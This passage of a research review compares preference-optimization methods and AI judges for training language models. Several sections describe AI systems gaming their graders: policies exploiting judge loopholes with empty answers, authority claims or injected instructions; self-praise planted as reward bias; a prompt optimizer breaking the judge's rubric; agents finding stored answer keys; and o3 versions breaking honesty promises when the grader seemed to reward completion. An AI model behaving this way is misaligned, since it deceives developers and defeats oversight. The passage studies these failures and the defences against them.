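| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

A reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. INPO still beat DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval when it was trained with the reward model, and switching to the preference model added another 5.0 points. About two thirds of the total gain over DPO on AlpacaEval, and about three quarters on Arena-Hard, therefore did not come from handling cycles.

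Cycles may not explain the rest either, because the preference model could have just been better at picking the answer people like. To separate these explanations, someone would have to check whether the gains came from prompts on which people's preferences form cycles. The evidence that self-play trains good policies is much stronger than the evidence for the original reason to use it.

### A population of opponents

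Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that one opponent is too few when preferences come from many different kinds of people. Their method, MNPO, extends the game to n players. Each policy tries to write an answer that people prefer to all n − 1 of the others, less the usual drift penalty:

J(π) = P(π's answer beats the other n − 1 answers) − τ × KL(π, π_start)

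The constant τ has the same role as β in the standard pipeline. At the equilibrium, all n players use the same policy and each wins 1/n of the time, so a win rate of 20% in a five-player game is as good as 50% in a two-player game. If the answers do have scores, the Bradley–Terry formula extends to more than two answers, and the probability that an answer comes first is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the answers. An answer with a score of 1 has a 73% chance of beating a single rival with a score of 0, but only a 58% chance of coming first against two such rivals.

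The version that the researchers actually trained is much less like a contest among many players. The current policy writes the answers, a reward model picks a winner and a loser, and the training loss pushes the following quantity towards a target:

log(π(winner) / π(loser)) − Σ λⱼ log(πⱼ(winner) / πⱼ(loser))

The policies πⱼ are recent versions of the policy, and the weights λⱼ set how much each one counts. The new policy has to favor the winner by more than its predecessors did. Those predecessors are the "opponents", but they don't generate answers for the judge to compare. The method becomes DPO when the starting model is the only opponent and the loss is chosen suitably, and INPO when the opponents are the starting model and the latest policy.

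Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds, and GPT-5-mini judged the results.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.15% | 44.97% |
| DPO | 54.35% | 45.63% |
| INPO | 56.09% | 48.03% |
| MNPO | 57.27% | 52.26% |

MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval is only 1.2 points, and a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The lead on Arena-Hard is larger, but the trained 9-billion-parameter model also scored well ahead of GPT-5 on that test, where GPT-5 got 41.42%. A fault in the test setup seems more likely than a real advantage over GPT-5. MNPO was also the only method to score above zero on a set of competition mathematics problems, but its 3.33% corresponds to one problem out of 30.

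The reward model that supplied the verdicts gives each answer a single score, so the preferences in this experiment could not have been cyclic. The results may show that comparing a policy with several of its predecessors helps, but they provide no evidence on whether MNPO handles conflicting or cyclic preferences better, which was the reason for using a population.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives a different theoretical reason to study games with many players. In its game, a policy writes k answers and the user picks one. Under a condition on the preferences, some policy wins at least k/(k + 1) of its contests against any rival that writes a single answer. This guaranteed win rate is 50% with one answer, as in the two-player game, and 75% with three.

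### Choosing opponents by rating

Self-play and MNPO both measure the policy against versions of itself. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) instead train it against a pool of other models, because they expect self-play to stall once the policy has caught up with its own best answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B against two larger models from the same family, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen3-8B.

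Elo-Evolve chooses among the opponents using Elo ratings, a system from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_policy) / 400))

The policy starts with a rating of 1350. Zhao and colleagues gave the opponents ratings of 1400, 1700 and 2000, based on their size and estimated ability. The policy should therefore beat the weakest opponent 43% of the time, the middle one 12% and the strongest 2%.

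After each match, the policy's rating changes by K × (S − E), where K is 32, S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the expected score. A win over the opponent rated 1400 adds 18 points, and a loss subtracts 14. A win over the opponent rated 2000 adds 31 points, and a loss subtracts less than one. The published algorithm sums these changes over a batch. If the code did exactly that, winning half of 128 matches against the weakest opponent would add nearly 300 points in a single step, so the actual code probably makes smaller updates.

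For each prompt, the algorithm draws an opponent at random, with a probability that falls as the gap between the ratings grows:

probability ∝ exp(−|R_policy − R_opponent| / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favors close matches. Zhao and colleagues found that T = 200 worked best of the three values they tried. At the first step, the rating gaps are 50, 350 and 650 points, so the three terms are e^(−0.25), e^(−1.75) and e^(−3.25), or 0.779, 0.174 and 0.039. Dividing each by their sum, 0.991, gives probabilities of about 79%, 18% and 4%. As the policy's rating rises, stronger opponents become more likely to be drawn.

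| Policy's rating | Qwen2.5-14B (1400) | Qwen2.5-32B (1700) | Qwen3-8B (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 1700 | 15% | 69% | 15% |
| 2000 | 4% | 18% | 79% |

The policy then writes a group of answers to the prompt, and the judge, Qwen3-14B, compares each one with the same answer from the chosen opponent. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and GRPO turns these rewards into group-relative advantages in the usual way.

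Close matches are useful because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all win or all lose. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and their results are independent. Against the opponent rated 2000, all eight would lose 83% of the time. Against the one rated 1400, all eight would get the same result only about 1% of the time. Real results for the same prompt are not independent, so the 1% figure is too low, but the difference would still be large.

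An outside opponent also provides a fixed standard, which a tournament lacks. If all eight answers are poor, a tournament still gives the best of them the full reward. In Elo-Evolve, all eight would probably lose and the policy would not change. The drawback is that a narrow win earns the same reward as a decisive one.

Elo-Evolve maximizes the policy's average win rate against the opponents it meets, rather than looking for a Nash policy, so it doesn't guarantee good results against other opponents. In the cycle of A, B and C, if every opponent in the pool gave answer A, the best response would be to give C every time, and a new opponent that always gave B would beat that policy 60% of the time. The ratings also give each model a single score, which Nash methods are designed to avoid. Elo's formula is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so it can't describe three models that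 beat each other in a circle. This matters less than it would in a reward, because the ratings only determine which opponent the policy meets.

### What Elo-Evolve achieved

Zhao and colleagues compared Elo-Evolve with training against a single fixed opponent and with pointwise training on scores from a reward model. These are the results after 500 steps:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
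|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.35% | 33.59% |
| Pointwise scores | 49.01% | 37.41% |
| Against its own starting model | 49.19% | 33.07% |
| Against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.20% | 35.84% |
| Against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.18% | 35.55% |
| Against Qwen3-8B | 46.46% | 34.26% |
| Elo-Evolve | 51.18% | 38.03% |

Elo-Evolve tied with the best fixed opponent on the ordinary win rate and led on the length-controlled win rate. But its length-controlled lead over pointwise training was only 0.6 points, and a win rate of 38% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The pointwise rewards also came from a different model, WorldPM, so even a larger gap might have reflected the quality of the two judges rather than the training methods.

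Pointwise training scored higher than training against any fixed opponent on the length-controlled measure, and higher than training against two of the three opponents in the pool on the ordinary one. The table therefore doesn't support the order Zhao and colleagues describe, with pointwise training at the bottom, fixed opponents in the middle and Elo-Evolve at the top. The best evidence for choosing opponents by rating is the comparison with fixed opponents, which used the same judge. Elo-Evolve led that comparison by at least 2.2 points after adjusting for length. It also spared the developer from guessing which opponent would work best.

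Much of the improvement came from longer answers. Elo-Evolve raised the ordinary win rate by 17.8 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 4.4. Training against the starting model raised the ordinary rate by 15.8 points and slightly lowered the length-controlled one. A rule gave an answer no reward if it was more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, but that still left plenty of room to win by writing more.

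To save computing time, Zhao and colleagues had each opponent answer every training prompt once in advance, then reused the stored answers throughout training. The opponents did not learn, so only the policy and the choice of opponent changed, although the paper calls the method "co-evolutionary".

This also casts doubt on the paper's explanation for a drop in Elo-Evolve's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations. The score rose from 7.84 to 8.04 out of 10 by step 300, then fell to 7.82 by step 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the main opponent at that stage, Qwen3-8B, which they say had got worse. But the falling scores they cite belong to a policy trained against Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B itself could not get worse, because its answers were already stored.

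### Who decides the matches

Training against opponents changes what the policy's answers have to beat, but it still requires a judge. In Elo-Evolve, Qwen3-14B decided every match, so the policy won by writing the answer that Qwen3-14B preferred. Zhao and colleagues present not having to train a reward model as an advantage, and they report that their judge was less noisy when comparing answers than when scoring them. But any preference the judge has for a certain style or length directly affects the reward, whichever opponent the policy faces.

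The approach doesn't require an AI's preferences either. Munos and colleagues define the game in terms of what a randomly chosen person would prefer. But using people directly is difficult because training requires so many comparisons. If each of Elo-Evolve's 500 steps used 128 prompts with eight answers each, training would take 512,000 comparisons. These would cost about $670,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human comparison.

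A preference model trained on human choices is far cheaper, because it needs the same kind of labels as an ordinary reward model and can then judge any number of matches. SPPO used such a model, PairRM. A developer who trusts human labels could therefore keep them and still train against opponents, although the model would be predicting preferences between answers that no person had compared.

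## Do models learn to exploit the judge?

Scores, tournaments and contests against opponents all rely on a judge to decide which answers are good, and every judge makes mistakes. Controlled experiments show that policies learn to exploit those mistakes, sometimes within a hundred training steps. In one experiment, a model solved more than a third of its test problems before training and almost none afterwards. A fixed reward model's scores similarly stop tracking quality when a policy trains against it for too long, but an AI judge reads every new answer, so outdated labels can't fully explain the problem.

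### Which flaw the policy finds first

Some AI judges accept answers that contain no work, such as strings of punctuation or bare claims to be correct. Testing a judge can reveal these flaws, but it doesn't show which ones a policy will exploit, because training can only reinforce answers that the policy actually writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measure both the judge and the policy, and multiply the results to get a flaw's exposure:

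exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge wrongly accepts

Lyu and colleagues used 256 answers per training step. If 4% of the policy's answers follow some empty pattern and the judge accepts half of them, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.5, or about 5.1 wrongly rewarded answers per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that makes up only 0.3% of answers has an exposure of about 0.7. Lyu and colleagues would expect the policy to exploit the first pattern first, even though the judge is much worse at spotting the second.

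To test this, they trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A program also checked the answers, but its results did not affect training. They tracked 14 types of empty answer known from earlier work, including gibberish, claims of authority and instructions to the judge.

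Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 classes, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data. Across three versions of the policy, every pattern appeared once at each level, so its frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled a judge.

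They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each, with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and these are the numbers of runs in which each measure picked out the pattern that the policy exploited first:

| Measure taken before training | Correct, out of 12 |
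|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 |
| How often the policy writes it | 2 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern the policy exploited ranked highest on the product of the two measures but on neither measure alone. Lyu and colleagues also did six runs with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited first and either the judge's error rate or the policy's habits predicted the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

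Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation started, as expected if a policy learns to exploit the judge after a certain number of mistaken rewards. The policies had received between 234 and 804 mistaken rewards by the time exploitation began.

The main weakness of the study is that the flaws were planted. In the main runs, junk made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the control runs without it showed no exploitation. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three versions of one small policy, so they are not fully independent. All the problems had known answers, unlike requests for advice or essays.

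### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems. The untrained policy solved the hard ones once or twice in eight tries and the easy ones five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only on the hard set. On the easy set, even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 did not spread.

Group-relative training offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group of eight, an accepted answer's advantage is

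√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is the earlier formula √((1 − q)/q), except that the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by seven instead of eight. Early in training, the judges that were easiest to fool accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. When the policy can rarely solve a problem honestly, an empty answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward.

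Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would not remove this effect. With acceptance rates of 20% and 65%, an accepted answer would still get more than twice the advantage on the hard problem (0.80 against 0.35). The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. This is still a problem for developers, who want to train on hard problems because the policy can learn most from them.

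### Patches, stronger judges and audits

Lyu and colleagues tried blocking known flaws in the judge by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two runs they blocked the pattern that fooled the judge most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as it had without the rule. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited a different one instead, starting 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

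Exposure predicted the new pattern in three of the four cases, and the miss is informative. The predicted pattern, text posing as a system message, fooled the judge 30% of the time. But the judge was already accepting 26% of all the policy's answers, so using the pattern hardly improved an answer's chances. What counts is the expected advantage:

(acceptance rate − average acceptance) / √(average × (1 − average))

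The predicted pattern has an expected advantage of about 0.09. The policy instead exploited a claim of authority, which fooled the judge 61% of the time and had an expected advantage of about 0.80. Multiplying expected advantage by the pattern's frequency gave slightly better predictions than exposure did.

Replacing the judge can help, but a larger or more accurate judge is not necessarily safer. xVerify, a specialized checker with half a billion parameters, accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.6, a general model with 35 billion parameters, accepted one kind of punctuation-only answer on 85% of problems, though it rejected nearly everything else. Among the weaker judges, one scored 97.9% on a standard accuracy test, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all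 three runs and the less accurate one in only one run.

An audit before training looks like a better guide, and it takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% of what a single training run generates, and tested each judge on 471 problems. In the main runs, every pattern that was first to spread rapidly had an exposure of at least 1.92.

But an audit covers only the patterns someone thought to look for, and it describes the policy as it was at the start of training. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the policy later switched to the second one. Once most answers in a group use the first exploit, the average reward is high, and only a pattern that fools the judge even more often can beat it. The second patterns had exposures of 0.89 to 1.46 before training, so a developer who used 1.92 as a safety threshold would have considered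 them safe.

### Biases in rubric judges

A judge that checks answers against a reference has a fairly narrow job. Judges that grade advice or writing against a rubric have more room for error, and their errors look less absurd. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a judge's score as a sum:

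score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores tends to average out over many answers, but bias doesn't. Reward hacking here means training that raises the average bias while true quality stays level or falls. It is hard to detect because a developer sees only the total score, not quality and bias separately.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a bias of their own. They added 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detected a particular feature in the answer. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on instruction following and on medical questions, adding one bias at a time. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and task.

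| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Models trained without an added bias scored 33.3 on the instruction benchmark and 47.4 on the medical one. The untrained model scored 31.7 and 42.8, so training left the self-praising policies worse than they started.

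The odds ratio compares how often good and poor answers contained the feature during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means good answers contained it more often. Within each task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that tends to appear in good answers gets reinforced along with them, while one that tends to appear in poor answers starts at a disadvantage. They had only six runs, but hacking began in the same order when they changed the size of the bonus.

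The policy never learned to exploit blessings in instruction following or the special format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the policy rarely producing them in those settings. The format was also hard to write. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the one task where the policy did exploit the format, its use grew much more slowly.

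A bonus of 0.5 is very large, given that Wang and colleagues count any clean score above 0.5 as a success. Real biases are presumably weaker and mixed together. The "clean" score also came from an AI judge with its own biases. But models can learn to praise themselves without a planted bonus. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a toy project, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the grades from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers. The 60 runs went in very different directions, and one result was a model that declared its own drafts complete and worthy of full marks.

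### Detection and hidden checks

Since the developer sees only the total score, Wang and colleagues tried to detect hacking from the training logs alone. They gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but did not tell it about the added bias. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut that might explain the difference, measured how often it appeared at different steps and narrowed down when it began. The best version of the agent estimated the start to within 16 steps of the reference point in five of the six runs. Its estimate for the sixth was 82 steps late, though the researchers' own estimate for that run spanned 142 steps.

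Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Self-praise in a single answer can look like enthusiasm, and it only becomes suspicious when it appears in most answers. The test is encouraging, but every run contained hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

A developer can also run some checks without the judge. Wahi (2026) recommends this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, after months of running systems in which one language model rewrites prompts and another judges the results. In one prototype, the model rewriting the prompts replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The surrounding software could then no longer read the judge's output, so it filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5. Because the human average was close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt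 as an improvement. In another case, agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%.

Wahi addresses this by giving fixed rules a veto over the judge. The system also keeps a set of test cases that the optimizer never sees, and plants "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. These systems changed prompts rather than a model's weights, and the largest test suite had 100 cases, so this practical experience doesn't establish how well the checks would work in reinforcement learning.

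Moving the hidden checks into the reward is not straightforward either. For a travel plan, a program can check whether the trains exist and the costs add up, but not whether the plan is good. A hidden check also stops being informative once it is part of the reward. A developer who keeps picking the training run that scores best on the check is optimizing against it too, just more slowly.

### Regularizing the gradient

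Another defense changes the training rather than the judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters, which was given the correct answer, scored the models' answers from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the judge's scores rose sharply during training, but the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to confuse the judge with stray formatting.

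The researchers compared this with the usual drift penalty and with their own method, and repeated everything with a program in place of the judge. These are the final accuracies:

| Training | 0.5B, AI judge | 1.5B, AI judge | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Drift penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
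| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% with the judge but rose to 72.9% with the program, so the judge clearly caused the collapse. The drift penalty prevented it. This fits the earlier finding that the penalty works much like stopping early, which helps if accuracy peaks early. Gradient regularization did better still, although the larger model still lost about eight points of accuracy because of the judge.

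The method subtracts a penalty from the average reward:

objective = average reward − γ × ‖gradient of average reward‖²

The gradient measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then favors flat regions, where a small change to the policy makes little difference to its reward. The reasoning is that two nearly identical answers should deserve nearly the same score, so if the judge scores one far higher, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a narrow peak in the reward is probably exploiting such an error.

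Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let P be the share of answer pairs that lie within a distance δ of each other but whose measured rewards differ by more than K. Assume that true quality changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that the true rewards in such a pair differ by at most Lδ, which is less than K. Then the reward's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

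2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and 10% of pairs affected, the excess is at least 0.013. The derivation linking flatness to fewer such pairs assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete, so the experiments support the method better than the theory does.

The method also adds little computing time. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and computes it again. In one set of experiments, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds. Training with the penalty and a weaker judge matched the results of training with a stronger judge and no regularization. The size of the gradient may also help detect hacking, since in the unregularized run it started rising when the hacking started.

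Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward could have flat regions where it is wrong, and that their method might steer the policy towards them. They saw no examples of this, but their test case was a narrow error in which odd formatting confused a weak judge. A general preference for long or self-praising answers would apply to almost any answer, so it might well produce a broad, flat region of undeserved reward. Nobody has shown that gradient regularization helps with biases like those in the rubric experiments.

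### Models that work out what the grader wants

The small policies in these experiments found their exploits by chance. A more capable model could reason about what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which doesn't require such reasoning. For example, a coding model might notice that it could cheat on the tests but decide not to because a grader would probably catch it. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, and it behaves well only as long as it expects to be checked.

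Ordinary testing can't detect reward-seeking, because a model that aims for the grader's reward and one that aims for what its developers intend will act the same whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, and the other's describe the reverse. The more closely the copies' behavior follows what the grader supposedly rewards, the more reward-seeking the model is. The researchers don't put these claims in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test there.

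They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
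| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion changed little. The 9% is more striking, because the model could keep its promise and nearly always did once it believed that the grader would reward it for doing so. The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations, in which the average tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied. The average tendency to side with one authority over another hardly changed when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

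Training a model to cheat seems to make this worse. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behavior towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 points on average, while a version trained in reward hacking shifted by 86.

How far this applies to other models is unclear. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks reward-seeking is now common among models. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was an individual's course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers. The o3 study tested versions from the middle of training, not the released model.

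Reward-seeking, or working out what the current grader rewards, could plausibly spread because it earns reward in nearly every task and so keeps being reinforced, while a trick that fools one grader earns reward only in the tasks that use that grader. *Physics of RL* studies this with a toy mathematical model and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough.

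To test arguments like this, researchers need to measure what makes a trait spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. They hope developers can then remove the pressure behind a bad trait instead of training against the trait itself.

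Reward-seeking would weaken most of the defenses against judge exploitation. Exposure depends on how often the starting policy writes a pattern, but a model that reasons about its judge might try something that never appeared in the audit. A hidden check works less well on a model that suspects it is there. The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more varied tasks, but this may not help because a competent reward-seeker does well on those too. Better judges still help, since a reward-seeker gains less from misbehaving when the judge is hard to fool, but they don't change the model's goal.

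### Do tournaments make exploitation better or worse?

None of these studies uses the same judge to compare hacking under tournament and pointwise rewards. This is a serious gap in the case for tournaments, since the judge's weaknesses are among the main objections to training without human labels. The closest evidence is that Yang and colleagues' tournament-trained policies kept their lead under a second judge, but that judge was also a Qwen model and may share the first one's weaknesses.

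Advantage calculations suggest that a tournament could reward exploits less than pointwise scoring does on hard prompts, but more on easy ones. Suppose one answer in a group of eight fools the judge. On a hard prompt where the other seven fail, a pointwise reward of 1 gives the exploit an advantage of 2.65, while ArenaRL's tournament gives it at most 1.53, the champion's advantage. On an easy prompt where five honest answers also pass, the pointwise advantage falls to 0.58, but an exploit that wins the tournament still gets 1.53. The tournament therefore removes the protection that easy prompts seemed to provide in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

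This assumes that the same trick works in both formats. An empty answer that passes when a judge sees it alone might look ridiculous beside a real one, but self-praise might still work. Wang and colleagues tested their hacked models on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers. Although the self-praising model trained on instructions was far worse at following instructions, it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without an added bias. But the self-praising medical model scored 8.5, compared with 10.6 for its counterpart without the bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that some hacked styles happen to match what the pairwise judge prefers.

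Training against a pool of other models adds a further risk. In Elo-Evolve, the opponents' answers are stored in advance and don't change, so a trick that exploits the judge would keep helping the model win. In a tournament, the trick stops giving any answer an advantage once all eight use it, though an answer without it would probably lose.

A direct test would not be difficult. It could use Lyu and colleagues' seeded policies and audited judges, and reward one set of runs by scores and another by rank.

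## Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

Advocates of tournaments and of training against opponents argue that an AI judge makes fewer mistakes when it compares two answers than when it scores each alone. Critics reply that comparing makes a judge easier to distract. Experiments support both sides, partly because the two sides measure different kinds of error.

Taking the majority of many verdicts reduces random error but not bias. If a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 11 verdicts is right 75% of the time, and more verdicts would bring that closer to 100%. A judge that favors confident answers will favor them in nearly all 11 verdicts, so a majority vote makes its mistakes look more certain without correcting them.

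The difference between a random judge and a biased one grows over a training run. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, one of them more assertive, and each verdict moves the policy one step towards the winner's style. If the judge picks at random, the policy typically ends up about 32 steps from where it started, in either direction. If the judge picks the assertive answer 60% of the time, the policy ends up about 200 steps more assertive.

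### When comparing should help

Suppose each score equals an answer's true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Subtracting one score from another combines the noise of both, which raises its standard deviation by a factor of √2. A direct comparison has noise of its own, and it orders the answers correctly more often if

σ(comparison) < √2 × σ(score)

Zhao and colleagues use this condition to justify Elo-Evolve. Whether it holds depends on the judge and the task. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to give numbers or make comparisons on seven tasks. Comparing produced fewer errors on all seven, even after the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons. It reduced the error rate from 46% to 17% for distances between cities, but only from 31% to 29% for the quality of advertising taglines, where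 "error" meant disagreement between people. Judging an essay or a travel plan is probably more like rating taglines.

Zhao and colleagues also claim that reaching an error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε with comparisons and 1/ε² with scores. Ignoring constants, an error of 1% would take 100 comparisons or 10,000 scores. But the standard 1/ε result assumes that every label is correct, and in the paper's own noise model some comparisons are wrong.

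Shah and colleagues analyzed the same noise model. With n measurements spread evenly over d items, the squared error per item is proportional to dσ²/n for both scores and comparisons, so halving the typical error takes four times as many measurements. A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), confirms that the choice between the two depends on their noise levels and the range of quality, not on the number of samples. The claim is also about learning a ranking from labeled examples, but Elo-Evolve instead uses a ready-made judge.

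### Elo-Evolve's noise measurement

To measure the noise, Zhao and colleagues had experts rate 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5. Qwen3-14B, the judge that supplied Elo-Evolve's rewards, scored each text five times and also compared pairs of texts. They report that the scores were 4.5 times as noisy as the comparisons.

The ratio is large mainly because the scores were so poor. When the experts' rating rose by a full point, the judge's score rose by only 0.028 points. The R-squared was 0.003, meaning that the experts' ratings explained 0.3% of the variation in the judge's scores. Zhao and colleagues then divided by the 0.028 to express the noise on the experts' scale:

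√2 × 0.707 / 0.028 = 35.7

Here 0.707 is the standard deviation of the part of the judge's scores that the experts' ratings don't explain. Dividing by a slope this close to zero makes the result very uncertain. With 1,086 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0 to 0.06, so the true ratio could be almost any number from about 2 up.

The judge's errors weren't all random, either. Based on the published score counts, random variation between readings explains only about half of the spread in the texts' average scores. The judge consistently scored some texts higher than others, but these weren't the ones the experts preferred.

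The comparisons were better, but by less than the ratio suggests. The third column below shows how often scores with a noise of 35.7 would order the texts correctly.

| Gap in expert rating | Comparisons right | Scores right (implied) | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 55.1% | 51.1% | 4.5 |
| 2 points | 63.5% | 52.2% | 6.1 |
| 3 points | 64.4% | 53.4% | 4.4 |
| 4 points | 56.2% | 54.5% | 1.4 |

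The headline figure of 4.5 times less noise comes from the first row, where it amounts to being right 55% of the time instead of 51%. The last row is more worrying because the judge was right only 56% of the time when comparing the best texts with the worst, which are four points apart. With the same noise as in the first row, it would have been right 69% of the time. There were only 53 such pairs, so chance may explain some of the shortfall. The paper also describes 1,037 pairs with five verdicts each, but its results cover 675 pairs with three verdicts each.

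A correlation near zero may also depend on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. Elo-Evolve's measurement therefore shows only that one judge did slightly better at comparing than at scoring, on one kind of text and against one set of raters.

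### Better evidence for comparisons

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a much stronger judge, GPT-5, which scored answers to chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different numbers and gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16.1%.

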